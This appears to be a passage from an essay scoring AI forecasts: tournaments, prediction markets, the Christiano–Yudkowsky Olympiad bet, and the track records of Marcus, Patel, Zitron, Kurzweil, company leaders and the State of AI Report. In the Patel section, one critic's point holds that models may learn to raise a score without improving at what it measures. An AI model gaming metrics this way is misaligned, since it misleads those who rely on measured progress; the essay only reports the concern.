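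Other questions concerned quantities that change slowly. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Predicting little change avoids such mistakes. On AI, the forecasters expected too little change, so a result that pools all the subjects may not apply to AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports the comparison with the simple rules only for all 38 questions combined, but a rough check is possible for MATH. For 2024, predicting no change from October 2022 gives 50.3%, the AI specialists' median was 80%, and the log-odds line through the 2021 and 2022 scores gives close to 99%. The actual record passed 90% during 2024, so the trend came closest, though it rested on only two scores, and the no-change rule did by far the worst. For Olympiad gold, the no-change rule would have given a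 probability of zero and received the worst possible Brier score, 1, while trend extrapolation had no series of scores to extend. Trend extrapolation therefore probably also won on AI questions with a series of past measurements, but the no-change rule almost certainly did not.

Forecasts of spending on the largest training runs provide a clearer comparison. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's figures with Epoch AI's, which were based on past growth. The last column of this table starts from each group's own estimate of 2022 spending and compounds that group's growth rate for four years.

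| Forecast | Spending in 2022 | Growth per year | Implied spending in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | $35 million | 6–11% | $45–53 million |
| Experts in all fields | $60 million | 6–20% | $75–122 million |
| Epoch AI | $60 million | 34–91% | $190–805 million |

By July 2026 the most expensive training run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, consistent with Epoch AI's range. Forecasters who expected a lower figure had given causal reasons. They thought that the recent growth was unsustainable, that companies were cutting costs, and that a shortage of text would keep models small. They also extrapolated from a flat period of several years in which, they said, costs had stayed at about $10 million. The experts had started with much higher forecasts and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters, so in this case the discussion made their forecasts less accurate.

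Hadshar found that some teams expected advanced AI soon because scaling laws might hold, while others expected it late because they might not. The superforecasters' answers depended on the question. They gave a 21% chance that philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that artificial general intelligence existed, and 75% by 2100. In a follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 of cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or change the world as much. The definitions differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap between these forecasts.

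### The Mathematical Olympiad

Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high-school students, to test a disagreement about how AI progresses. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, much as trends would suggest, while Yudkowsky thought sudden leaps were more likely. In an exchange that began in late 2021, Christiano put the chance of AI reaching a gold-medal standard by 2025 at under 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at over 16%.

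In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold. But people had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45% at one point before the July 2025 contest.

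Google DeepMind and OpenAI then both reached gold. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Google's system was a single model that worked within the time limit and needed no translation. Willison also quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown, who said that its model was a general reasoning model rather than one built for the Olympiad. Brown credited the result to new techniques for tasks whose answers are hard to check. All the systems failed the sixth and hardest problem that year, but several achieved perfect scores in 2026.

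If we treat Christiano's limit of 8% and Yudkowsky's of 16% as exact forecasts, their Brier scores are 0.85 and 0.71. The superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95, and the XPT specialists' 8.6% scores 0.84. The market's 45% scores 0.30, but its traders had seen the near miss of 2024. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than all of them. The outcome favours a 16% forecast over an 8% one by a factor of two. That is modest evidence, and one event can't show that Yudkowsky's view of progress is right.

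### Which questions crowds got wrong on Metaculus

Metaculus gives a broader picture because it has asked many kinds of question about AI. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organisation, analysed a tournament it had commissioned on the platform in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. The crowd's forecasts were neither too high nor too low overall, but the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers.

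Open Philanthropy doubts that AI improves quickly on tests while the rest of the field lags behind, because some of the measures other than test scores had little to do with AI. One was the combined power of the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another measure, the number of new papers over six months, may depend more on conference deadlines than on underlying growth.

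Some of the benchmark errors came from expecting too little change. For one question, forecasters predicted the best score as of January 2022 on One Billion Word, a text-prediction test where lower scores are better. A new record had appeared a few days before the question closed. The crowd's median forecast was 21.46, with half its probability between 21.16 and 21.54. Nine months later the record was 20.25. The best forecasters had apparently assumed the record would stay the same, as the no-change baseline does.

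The crowd also did only slightly better than spreading probability evenly over the allowed range, which scores zero. Its average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for numeric questions across the whole site. In a separate analysis of all its AI questions, Metaculus found that its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. Both findings can be true, because an even spread is much easier to beat than a trend.

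### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the following year. Most of the 421 respondents were early in their careers, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Earlier record | Median forecast | Result |
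|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast beat the no-change baseline on all five benchmarks. It was almost exactly right on two, but 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI found two likely reasons for the Cybench error in the explanations that a few dozen respondents had given. Some respondents hadn't extended the trend on existing benchmarks. They had argued that the tasks were very hard, without saying how that led to their number. Others thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest that their models were dangerous. This second argument relied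 on a plausible mechanism, companies' incentives, but the companies published their scores anyway.

On SWE-bench Verified, good causal arguments led respondents to predict too high a score. They pointed out that reasoning models were well suited to programming and that companies tuned their models for this benchmark. They also expected the score to keep climbing a steep S-curve towards its ceiling. Epoch AI thought these arguments were broadly right and could not explain why the result was seven points below the forecast. The gap may just be normal error for a one-year forecast.

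The respondents did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Many had applied past growth of two to three times a year to an outdated figure. Even from the correct starting point of about $6.4 billion, threefold growth would have given only $19 billion. Extrapolation failed here because growth sped up, with revenue increasing 4.8-fold.

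Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many argued that models could not invent truly new threats. They may have been right, but their argument left out OpenAI's other criterion, which allowed a high rating if a model gave meaningful help to people with basic training. In contrast, respondents overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the actual share was about 0.6%.

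### Ajeya Cotra's ten tasks for 2026

Many things people want to know about AI have no benchmark. In January 2026, alongside the time-horizon forecast, Ajeya Cotra chose two tasks in each of five areas. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task in each area by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra's newsletter, scored them as of August 13 with help from two AI models.

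| Area | Task given 80% | Status in August | Task given 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Achieved | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not achieved |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Far from achieved |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of roughly festival standard | Not achieved |
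| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel of low commercial quality | Probably achieved | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not achieved |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Achieved | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

Cotra's probabilities imply that about five of the ten tasks will be done by the end of the year. In August, with more than four months left, two were done, or up to four counting the probable and ambiguous cases. If four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones succeed, the average Brier score will be 0.16, which is the expected score for well-calibrated forecasts of 80% and 20%. Cotra had the impression that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than expected.

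The mathematics paper task was ambiguous because AI had proved publishable results, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper unaided. Later proofs, in the autumn, settled whether AI could do the mathematics but not whether it could write the paper. Scoring such tasks requires judgment. The two AI models gave different answers about the birthday party. One answered that it had probably happened somewhere without anyone documenting it, and the other that it probably hadn't happened.

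Cotra's task forecasts did not extrapolate a measured trend, and most are closest to unaided judgment. But when scoring the wedding task, Cotra explained the lack of success causally, saying that agents' unreliability and poor judgment matter more in a large real-world project. AI progressed much faster than Cotra expected in mathematics, and roughly as expected in organising and video. This fits the idea that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer.

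### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a regular panel in 2025 to see how experts' views change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on an early question, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The 277 experts who answered included computer scientists, people in industry, economists and think-tank researchers, according to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

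OpenAI released its proof on the Navier-Stokes problem about a year later, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed within three months. The experts' 60% forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16 as a yes-or-no prediction, but that score doesn't reflect how late they expected the result. If they had spread their 60% evenly over the 15 years, they would have given the first year only about a 4% chance. They were still much closer than the researchers of 2023, who gave even odds of it happening by around 2050.

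The panel also forecast when AI models would match superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of AI models with those of people. This allows an unusually direct comparison with a trend extrapolation. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and a linear extrapolation had them matching superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the panel's median forecasts, released in February 2026, were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

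Later in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that models had probably caught up. On that measure, straight-line extrapolation predicted better than all three groups. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would score on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, rejects the finding in *Not So Fast*. It has not found AI models equal to superforecasters in its own work, and it notes that professional forecasters still lead in Metaculus's contests. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection to the old data is fair. The institute planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in the autumn.

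Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the panel raised its forecasts of how much AI will change society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a ten-point scale of a technology's effect on society, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. Neither revision can be scored before 2040.

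The panel also forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. METR's older trend, a doubling every seven months, would give almost exactly those figures, while the more recent rate of doubling every four months would give about 6.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

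METR's November figure of 27 hours is for a 50% success rate. If horizons at an 80% success rate are still between a sixth and a quarter as long, the best public models already have 80% horizons of about 4.5 to 7 hours. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that most of the panel expected too little progress over eight months.

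## The records of public sceptics and enthusiasts

Public commentators pick their own questions and rarely give a probability, whereas tournament organisers choose the questions, set the deadlines and ask for probabilities. Commentators' records therefore depend heavily on who scores them. Two people scored the same list of seven predictions at 46% and 100%.

### What Gary Marcus claimed

Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need help from symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules. Some of his claims concern the reliability of existing systems, and others concern what neural networks will be able to do in future. These two kinds of claim need separate scores, because a system can become far more capable and still be unreliable.

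In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus listed ten limits of neural networks, such as needing huge amounts of data and giving answers that people could not fully trust. He qualified these limits with the words "thus far", so taken literally they describe only the systems of 2018, though they are easy to read as predictions.

In August 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published tests of GPT-3 in MIT Technology Review. In one, a thirsty person accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had no real grasp of the world it wrote about. The tests were good evidence that GPT-3 was unreliable, but weak evidence about its successors, which handle stories like this easily.

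The article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" followed in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. Its title sounds like a forecast that progress was about to stop, which was wrong, but the text was more careful. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months — and especially the DeepSeek*, from early 2025, Marcus summarised the article as arguing that more data and compute alone would not produce artificial general intelligence, that scaling laws were observed regularities and not laws of physics, and that developers would need new techniques. He counted GPT-4 as one more huge advance, but said he had been agnostic in 2022 about how many more there would be. Because his forecast allowed for any number of further advances, it is hard to contradict.

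Marcus's claim about new techniques has proved more accurate, since reasoning models needed a different kind of training. He also argues that newer systems are partly the hybrids he had recommended. His main example is DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, whose training used a rule-based program to check some kinds of answer.

This defence depends on how broadly one defines a hybrid. Rules graded R1's answers during training, but the finished model answers without them. If grading by rules makes a system a hybrid, then a network that learns a board game is one too, because the game's rules decide who won. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits Marcus's description much better, since Claude relied on the proof checker Lean while working on it. Marcus concedes that the 2022 article did not anticipate how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might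 work.

### Three ways to score him

Marcus made seven predictions for 2024 and counted all seven as correct. When he asked for a critique, a forum user wrote the opposite of each prediction and judged which version better matched what happened that year.

| Prediction for 2024 | Critic's score (0 to 1) | Main point in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | The critic counted more than 20 |
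| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | OpenAI announced o3 but not GPT-5 |
| Price wars | 1 | None |
| Very little lasting advantage for any company | 0.8 | The same few companies stayed ahead |
| No robust solution to hallucinations (invented facts) | 1 | None |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Whether trials count as adoption |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 | Whether Nvidia's profits count |

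The total was 3.25 out of 7, or 46%, though the critic thought 4 or even 5 could be defended. Most of the gap between this total and Marcus's own count comes from disagreements about what the predictions meant. For example, both accepted that OpenAI had not released GPT-5 in 2024, but the critic thought reasoning models were a massive advance under another name. Marcus replied that he had explicitly named GPT-5 as a yardstick and deserved credit.

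The sceptic was right on the narrow question of whether GPT-5 would be released before 2025. In January 2024 a prediction market gave this a 76% chance, which earned a Brier score of 0.58, while a forecast of 20% would have scored 0.04. But his forecast would have misled a reader who wanted to know whether AI would advance much in 2024. The release of a model with a particular name is easier to score than a "massive advance", but less important.

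Inverting predictions also puts precise ones at a disadvantage, because the opposite of "7–10 models" is every other number. Marcus pointed out that only about two such models existed when he wrote. His range was much too low, but it was closer to 20 than the no-change baseline was. For adoption, the critic's "opposite" was that AI would spread either hardly at all or about as fast as any technology in US history, which leaves out adoption that is fast but not exceptional. Marcus replied that many companies had tried AI without lasting results. Accepting his reading of the adoption and GPT-5 predictions would raise his score to 5.25, or 75%.

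For 2025, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions as correct. That is a good record only if the predictions were difficult. Someone who chose 17 events that were each 95% likely would expect to get about 16 right. His review of the year mentions that artificial general intelligence had not arrived, that language models still made things up, and that few AI companies apart from Nvidia made a profit. A forecaster who expected no change would have got all of these right. More contentiously, he described GPT-5 as underwhelming, although it scored far above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's capability index.

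*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by the GitHub user davegoldblatt, covers 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts that Marcus had published since May 2022, so its result doesn't depend on a few hand-picked predictions. Claude and ChatGPT separately judged the claims against the evidence available on March 2, 2026. Among the claims that could be checked, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and he was most accurate when he pointed to a specific technical fault.

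In a Hacker News discussion reproduced on frontpage, the dataset's creator said the two sets of verdicts agreed on the clearest groups of claims, including those about security flaws and a financial bubble. One reader noted that the sceptic was wrong about a crash according to the analysis, which the reader thought was his best-known forecast. So he was right about faults that people could test immediately but, up to March 2026, wrong about the collapse he expected to follow.

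The method has serious limits, several of which its creator acknowledged. Language models judged claims about language models, and nobody had checked all their verdicts. Claude's verdicts, which supplied the main results, had no published table of evidence. ChatGPT's verdicts relied on AI companies' documents, which are unlikely to confirm harsh criticism of those companies.

Counting claims also gives the most weight to whatever a writer repeats most often. The dataset has nearly five claims per post. A writer who said in 99 posts that chatbots invent facts, and in one post that the industry would collapse within a year, would score 99% accuracy even if the industry thrived. A commenter on frontpage suggested linking the claims into chains, so that a true statement would earn less credit when it supported a false conclusion. That would be much closer to testing mechanism-informed judgment,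 in which the conclusion matters at least as much as the premises.

### His predictions for 2026

In another list of predictions, for 2026, Marcus wrote that artificial general intelligence would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he doubted that many people would publicly disagree. The prediction was still correct in early December 2026. He also expected AI to become an issue in the midterm elections, and it did, at least through opposition to data centres. According to the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), that opposition became a campaign issue and helped critics of data centres win primaries.

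The rest are harder to score. Marcus expected work on hybrid systems to "escalate", without saying from what level or by how much. He called 2025 the year of the peak bubble but added that valuations might rise before they fell, so neither a rise nor a fall in 2026 would prove him wrong. He wrote that President Trump "may eventually" distance himself from AI. He expected home robots to be all demonstration and very little product, and scoring that depends on how many sales count as "very little". He also predicted that his list would do less well than the previous year's, because the field had become more open to new ideas, but that prediction can't be scored until all the others are.

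The list also contains almost nothing about what language models would be able to do in 2026. Even if every item proves correct, the list gave no warning that AI would settle two Millennium Prize Problems that year, and a hit rate doesn't account for such omissions.

### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, argued that language models do not learn on the job (Patel, 2025). This sceptical argument is easier to test because it concerns one missing ability. An employee gets better over months by noticing mistakes and picking up colleagues' preferences, whereas a model loses most of what it has learned when a session ends. He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written notes.

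From this, Patel concluded that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped in mid-2025. Patel also gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, by 2028, and even odds that it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

The argument about learning explains why these abilities might take a while, but Patel based the dates on loose extrapolations from past progress. For taxes, Patel thought that AI's use of computers was about where language had been with GPT-2, and noted that getting from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken four years. For learning on the job, Patel had no particular solution in mind and noted that GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier.

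In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) still described his position as moderately bearish in the short term and explosively bullish in the long term. On November 13, 2026, he published a new forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), predicting that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

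Progress in mathematics was a major reason. Patel had also seen evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. After three months inside Anthropic, METR had concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported that Claude led over 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

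Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeated the original observation that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness, remarking that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize Problems but could not work as a video editor. But Patel now thinks that AI can automate AI research without learning on the job, because much of that research has measurable results, such as a model's loss on unseen text. The automated researchers could then find a way for models to learn. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had suggested in a reply to the 2025 essay that AI research might be automated before models learned as efficiently as people.

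One critic objected that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure, and that models may learn to raise a score without improving at what the score was meant to measure. Patel answered that there are many independent measures, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, and that real improvements show up on most of them.

None of the forecast dates has arrived, so Patel's change of mind does not show that the earlier forecasts were wrong. The change is also small compared with Patel's view in 2025, which was that a system able to learn on the job might quickly become superintelligent, with even odds of human-like learning by 2032. The new date of 2030 is only two years earlier. But Patel had been more cautious early in 2026, when superintelligence seemed at least most of a decade away.

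The State of AI Report forecasts that by its 2027 edition an AI agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for a customer, without an upgrade to the underlying model. This is a clear test of the claim about learning. If the forecast comes true, the obstacle Patel described will have started to shrink.

### Ed Zitron and company accounts

Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer who runs a public relations firm, bases most of his scepticism on business arguments. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu compared Zitron's predictions with companies' later results. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft also no longer knew how to grow and were forcing AI into their products out of desperation. Meta's revenue grew 22% in both 2024 and 2025, and 30% in the first half of 2026. Revenue at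 Microsoft and at Google's parent company grew by at least 14% in each period.

Zitron also said that Google's goal of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should be fired. Gemini reached 750 million by the end of the year. Zitron gave no probability, but Luu argues that wording this strong implies near certainty. Even at 99%, one such miss has a Brier score of 0.98. A forecaster who always says 99% has to be right about three times in four to match the score of someone who always says 50%.

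These predictions are easier to judge than one about a "massive advance", because companies publish their revenue. But they test Zitron's view of the companies far more than any account of how neural networks work. A firm can lose money on a model that keeps improving, and Luu notes that existing models would keep their abilities even if OpenAI and Anthropic collapsed.

Zitron has also made technical claims. In 2024 he argued that hallucinations would not become much rarer, and that this would keep AI near its existing level. Luu thinks both the forecast and the mechanism were wrong. Programmers could already have a model run its code and revise it until the tests passed, so fewer of its mistakes reached the final program.

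Luu's choices also affected this record. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, read or skimmed the posts it cited, and removed predictions that nothing could disprove or that were almost certain to come true. One removed prediction was that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money within 12 to 24 months. A Reddit user had scored it as a failure because OpenAI survived, but OpenAI raised the money, so the prediction was correct as stated. Luu left it out because a company that loses money must do one or the other.

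The essay's tone is openly hostile, and Luu expects it to contain several errors. A more sympathetic reviewer might have found more successes, but the revenue figures would still contradict some of Zitron's most confident statements.

### Ray Kurzweil's accelerating curves

Enthusiasts' records vary just as much depending on who scores them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has forecast since 1990 that technology will improve at an accelerating rate. His accuracy is widely reported as 86%, based on a count of 147 predictions in which 115 were judged correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Luu graded the Wikipedia list of predictions that one article had cited in support of the 86% figure and found only 7% of them right.

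Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, had volunteers assess predictions for 2009 that Kurzweil had made ten years earlier. They rated a little over 40% of them true or weakly true. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did clearly worse in a later exercise by Armstrong. The spread between 7% and 86% comes partly from which predictions were scored and partly from how strictly the scorers read them. For example, a scorer could pass a prediction that people will "routinely" use some device because a few million do, or fail it because most people don't.

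Luu blames Kurzweil's errors on following the general shape of a curve while ignoring what produced it. Around 2000, Kurzweil expected computer performance to grow at an ever faster exponential rate. Engineers in the chip industry knew that the recent burst of speed was temporary and that shrinking transistors would soon bring smaller performance gains than before. Undergraduate courses covered this at the time, so a forecaster who had asked about the mechanism would have done better.

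Not all of Kurzweil's failures count against trend extrapolation, though. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and would be adding more than a year every year within a decade. By Luu's figures, life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Extending the US trend for ten years gives a gain of only about two years. Kurzweil's forecast came from a causal theory that each technology speeds up the development of the next. He rounded up the data to fit the theory and then expected the trend to accelerate.

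Ray Kurzweil's best-known AI forecast, that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029, is still unresolved. It looked extreme when he made it, but it is now close to what many people in the industry expect. If it proves correct, it will be a striking success for a forecaster whose method failed on many other subjects.

Luu's review also shows why these percentages are a poor way to compare people. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mainly by making very conservative predictions and betting against people who had made rash ones. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, scored only 50%, but Luu considered his general picture of the future quite accurate. Caplan's score was twice as high, but his predictions gave readers less new information.

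### Company leaders' deadlines

Company leaders often give dates, which makes their predictions look more testable than most. In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) judged that the 90% prediction had not come true by September 2025. Amodei did not say whether he meant code at Anthropic, at technology companies or in the whole world. AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies, so the forecast could count as somewhat early or badly wrong, depending on which he meant.

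OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that "we may see" the first AI agents join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) gave the forecast partial credit, because some companies were using agents but the effect on output was doubtful. The word "may" makes Altman's forecast hard to prove wrong, as "may eventually" does for Marcus's.

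Collections of failed deadlines make enthusiasts look worse at forecasting than they are. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 missed predictions that 30 people made between 1950 and 2025. Because it includes only misses, readers can't tell from it how often these people were right.

### The State of AI Report's 69 forecasts

The best-documented record on the enthusiasts' side is that of the annual *State of AI Report*, which makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. The State of AI Report (2026) lists 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made since 2018. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if partial successes count as half. Grading every prediction is far better than grading only the memorable ones, but the forecasters grade their own work.

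Some of the grades they gave themselves are generous. In 2021 they predicted that a network would match the best ImageNet score, 90.88%, with a tenth as many parameters, and they recorded a hit for one that scored 89.53% with about a fifth as many. They counted their prediction of the first model with 10 trillion parameters as a hit because Microsoft had demonstrated that it could train models of up to 32 trillion. They also counted a hit for predicting AI agents that surpass people in large and rich games, on the evidence that two systems had made "progress in this direction".

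The grading rules forbid editing a prediction's wording. Yet the State of AI Report notes that its 2024 edition broadened a forecast that a large AI company would acquire a maker of specialised chips, so that building one also counted. The evidence for that hit was reported fundraising by Altman and chip development at large technology companies. Regrading these four hits as partial successes would lower the strict rate from 48% to 42%, and the rate with half credit from 57% to 54%. The grading was lenient in places, but not enough to change the overall conclusion.

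The State of AI Report's results for forecasts made from 2018 to 2024 also differed by subject. With half credit, it scored 75% on products and company behaviour and 63% on research, but 44% on hardware and 38% on both investment and geopolitics. The samples are small. With only four investment forecasts, one more success among them would have raised that score from 38% to 63%. Still, the pattern makes sense, because the outcome of a takeover or a diplomatic dispute can depend on a handful of people.

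None of the forecasts came with a probability, so the 48% hit rate is hard to interpret. It would be excellent if each event had been 10% likely, but terrible if each had been 90% likely. The State of AI Report says it favours unlikely events. Some of its forecasts probably fit that description, such as a computer-generated video game becoming the most watched on Twitch, but others were safe, such as little progress on binding global rules for AI. Most of the forecasts are unaided judgments about single events, so the record is little help in comparing trend extrapolation with mechanism-informed judgment.

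The State of AI Report found that its misses were more often wrong about timing than direction. Its 2018 forecast that access to Asian chip makers would become part of the trade war between the United States and China had not come true after one year, but chips were central to US export controls by 2022. Blaming timing can be too forgiving, since almost any failed forecast of growth can be called early. In 2023 the team predicted that within a year someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model. They graded the prediction a miss and now say it was later "overtaken by events". Poleg estimates, however, that no training run had cost that much by July 2026.

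## Forecasts of AI in use: driverless cars, radiology, robots and office work

An AI system may match a professional on a test and still go unused because it costs too much or fails too often, or because nobody will accept the blame for its mistakes. People who know a field well can often name such obstacles, which benchmark scores and compute curves don't measure. Mechanism-informed judgment should therefore have its best chance of beating trend extrapolation in forecasts of adoption.

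### Driverless cars

By August 2012, Google's experimental cars had driven 300,000 miles on public roads, with a person ready to take over. Companies soon began announcing dates for cars that would need no driver.

| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will ride in driverless cars within five years | Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
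| Ford, 2016 | Taxis without steering wheels by 2021 | Ford shut down its driverless-car venture in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017 | Large-scale driverless taxis in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging passengers in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019 | Over a million driverless taxis in 2020 | Tesla started a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

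Most of these forecasts were business plans, and the companies gained from sounding confident. The main argument against them was that cars would keep meeting rare situations that testing had missed, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. If there are 10,000 kinds of rare event and each happens once in 100 million miles, a car meets one about every 10,000 miles. A developer who tests for 10 million miles and fixes every problem that comes up will have seen only about 10% of the kinds, so the car will still meet an unfamiliar one about every 11,000 miles. Testing for 100 million miles covers about 63% of them, but the car will still meet an unfamiliar one about every 27,000 miles. A car can therefore drive flawlessly in a demonstration years before it can drive without supervision.

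Proving that a driverless car is safe also takes a lot of driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it killed no more people per mile than human drivers do. Forecasters could have made the same calculation in 2012, when Brin made his promise.

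However, we can't get a date from the argument alone, because its example assumes that learning to handle one odd event doesn't help with the others. Waymo's cars clearly did learn more generally than that. The company gave about 700,000 driverless rides in 2023 and about 14 million in 2025. It served five US metropolitan areas in 2025 and about ten early in 2026. By its own analysis of 127 million driverless miles, its cars had roughly 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same roads.

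Some sceptics of driverless cars claimed too early that they had been proved right. California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. The following January, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described the sceptics as "ultimately validated". General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis at the end of 2024, but by then Waymo was growing fast.

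### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks once directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On January 1, 2018, he published a list of predictions with dates up to 2050, and he has graded them every New Year since. In most of them, he predicts that something will not happen before a given year. Brooks (2022) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that he was reacting to hype, including the belief that truck drivers were about to lose their jobs.

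Brooks expected driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours, no earlier than 2022. Waymo launched two years before that, in 2020, but in Phoenix's suburbs rather than the city itself. He expected such services in ten major cities no earlier than 2025, which was very close. But he thought no service would let people choose where to get in and out, even within one part of a city, before 2032. On an ordinary reading of that forecast, Waymo has offered this to anyone in San Francisco since June 2024.

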